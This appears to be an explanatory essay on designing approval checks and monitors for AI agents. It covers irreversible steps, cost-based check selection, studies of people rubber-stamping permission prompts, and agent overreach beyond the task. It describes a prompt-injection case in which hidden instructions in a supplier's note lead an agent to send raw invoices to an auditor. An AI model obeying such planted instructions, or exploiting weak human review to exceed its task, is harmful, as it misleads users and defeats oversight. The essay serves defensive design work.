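The order of steps can make a large difference. Suppose a task has ten steps, one of them irreversible, and each of the other nine has a 2% chance of ending the run. If the irreversible step comes first, the person has about a 17% chance of inheriting an unfinished task with a permanent effect already in place. If it comes last, a failure in any of the earlier steps leaves nothing permanent.

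An approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them, rather than as the agent describes them, and checking again if any of these change after the review. It makes sense for an approval to lapse if the data change too. For example, an agent that gets permission to delete 12 test records shouldn't use it an hour later if the same command would then delete 400 real ones.

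Deciding when to ask can be partly mechanical. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose blocking a tool call if one of three conditions isn't met, and telling the user which one:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Information the tool requires | "Give Sarah a bonus", with no amount and several Sarahs | Asks for the missing details |
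| Confirmation of the current state | A web page never showed whether a form went through | Makes one limited check, then hands off if still unsure |
| Authority for this step | A payment that the user never explicitly approved | States the consequences and asks |

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The systems remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the action was authorised, so the checks also interfered with a fair amount of legitimate work.

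### Choosing which actions deserve a check

A person can't review everything, so a harness has to decide where to spend their attention. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, present a method that makes this choice separately for each tool call. It estimates p, the probability that the call is wrong, and c, how bad the consequences would be on a scale from 0 to 1. It then works as follows:

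1. If the user's request is too ambiguous, ask for clarification.
2. If the agent is relying on out-of-date information that it can refresh, check that information again.
3. List the options that suit the action. A reversible change can run in a sandbox first, and an action with serious irreversible consequences can go to a person for approval. Any action can run directly or after an automatic check.
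4. Choose the option m with the lowest total cost, J(m) = γpc + λk + μq.

Here γ is the share of errors that would remain after the check, k is the computing required and q is the burden of interrupting someone. The weights λ and μ set how much k and q matter compared with harm. The next table applies the formula to three made-up calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. It uses λ = 0.02, μ = 0.015 and the values of γ, k and q from the simulation. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

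| Call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | Not available |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | Not available | **0.061** |

A method that looked only at the chance of error would treat all three alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL on simulated tasks of 20 actions each, and 14% of the actions were irreversible. They adjusted every method with checks to use the same amount of computation. They counted a task as harmful if at least one action with serious consequences went wrong.

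| How the system chose its checks | Harmful tasks | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| By chance of error | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| By chance of error times consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with automatic checks only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for the whole task | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Taking consequences into account helped a lot. CASEL's more elaborate formula reduced harm no more than multiplying the two estimates did, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals. Most of the benefit came from matching the check to the action's reversibility, and CASEL did about half as well without it. The risk budget was meant to limit the total risk an agent took over a task, but it made results worse for the same amount of checking. Once the agent had used up its budget, the system used its checks on harmless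 actions late in the task.

These results depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how well the checks work. Their simulation assumes that approval by a person removes 96% of errors. When they made every check half as effective, the share of harmful tasks under CASEL rose from 7% to 21%. The method also has no term for how long an answer takes, so it can ask someone who will reply too late.

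### When people approve without looking

The evidence on real approvals is much less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

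An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed only 6 that they caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But even if people were three times as vigilant with their own data, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

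The 13.6% figure undermines CASEL's main assumption. If approval removed only 13.6% of errors, the cost of using it for the irreversible transfer above would rise from 0.061 to 0.209. That is higher than the cost of running the transfer with no check, and CASEL would choose automatic verification instead.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve or block every action. Another first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask me" for 114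 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead.

People seem to catch more unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them better information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people make 12 approval decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. With a prompt that arranged the same facts around the likely consequence, they approved the fewest, 24%, and took 33 seconds, but the advantage over the log could be due to chance. People also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed.

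Approval prompts typically show a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, although the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports.

Answering 100 prompts at 33 seconds each takes 55 minutes, so detailed prompts are practical only if they are rare. One way to make them rare is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it, an approach that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in several products. Another is to ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, though they may also have more opinions about plans than about commands.

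For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. For example, a harness that stops requesting approval for deletions after ten quick approvals could be relying on approvals the person gave without reading the prompts.

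### When the agent can't wait

Some tasks need an irreversible step early on. An agent organising a conference may have to pay a non-refundable deposit on a hall before it can print the invitations. The agent then has to hand back control before it pays, having checked as much of the later work as possible, such as whether the speakers are free that day. People can also pay extra to keep a step reversible. If a refundable booking costs £50 more and a cancellation would otherwise lose £500, the extra is worth paying when the chance of cancelling is above 10%.

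Waiting can also do harm. Suppose an agent repairing an online shop has a 5% chance of making a mistake that would cost £10,000, and a reviewer would catch 80% of such mistakes. Asking first saves £400 on average. If the shop is offline and losing £100 a minute, a ten-minute wait costs £1,000, so the agent should go ahead. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the review saves £68 on average, which is less than the cost of a one-minute wait.

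This calculation changes if the agent can reduce the cost of waiting. A shop that can show its catalogue while checkout is closed may lose much less money per minute. So the agent should put the system into the safest state it can reach with reversible steps before it asks a person. If no reversible step would help, somebody has to decide in advance how much risk the agent may take alone, because the delay is already costing money by the time it asks.

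### Reversible steps that add up

Checking each action separately can miss a combination that nobody can undo. Someone can restore a deleted database from its backup, or replace a deleted backup by copying the database, but not if an agent has deleted both. CASEL assigns reversibility to one call at a time, so it would catch this only if its estimate for the second deletion took the first into account. The timing condition covers this case because it concerns the state of the whole system.

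Small changes can also add up to a repair that takes too long. Suppose each change takes a minute to undo, the undo window is 60 minutes, and the person's delay averages 10 minutes. A 95% chance of recovery requires leaving about 30 minutes for the delay, so the agent should stop or save a checkpoint after about 30 changes, even though each is easy to reverse.

Hossain and colleagues studied a related problem, in which permitted steps combine into something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine on its own.

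A monitor that records which files each new file came from detected 89% of 120 violations of varying complexity. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of unsafe effects that went ahead fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. People still had trouble recognizing unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. With each of the two most detailed prompts, they approved 7 of 30 such requests.

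A harness could keep a similar record of backups and other ways to undo the agent's work. It could then treat deleting the last copy as irreversible, even if the same command had been harmless an hour earlier.
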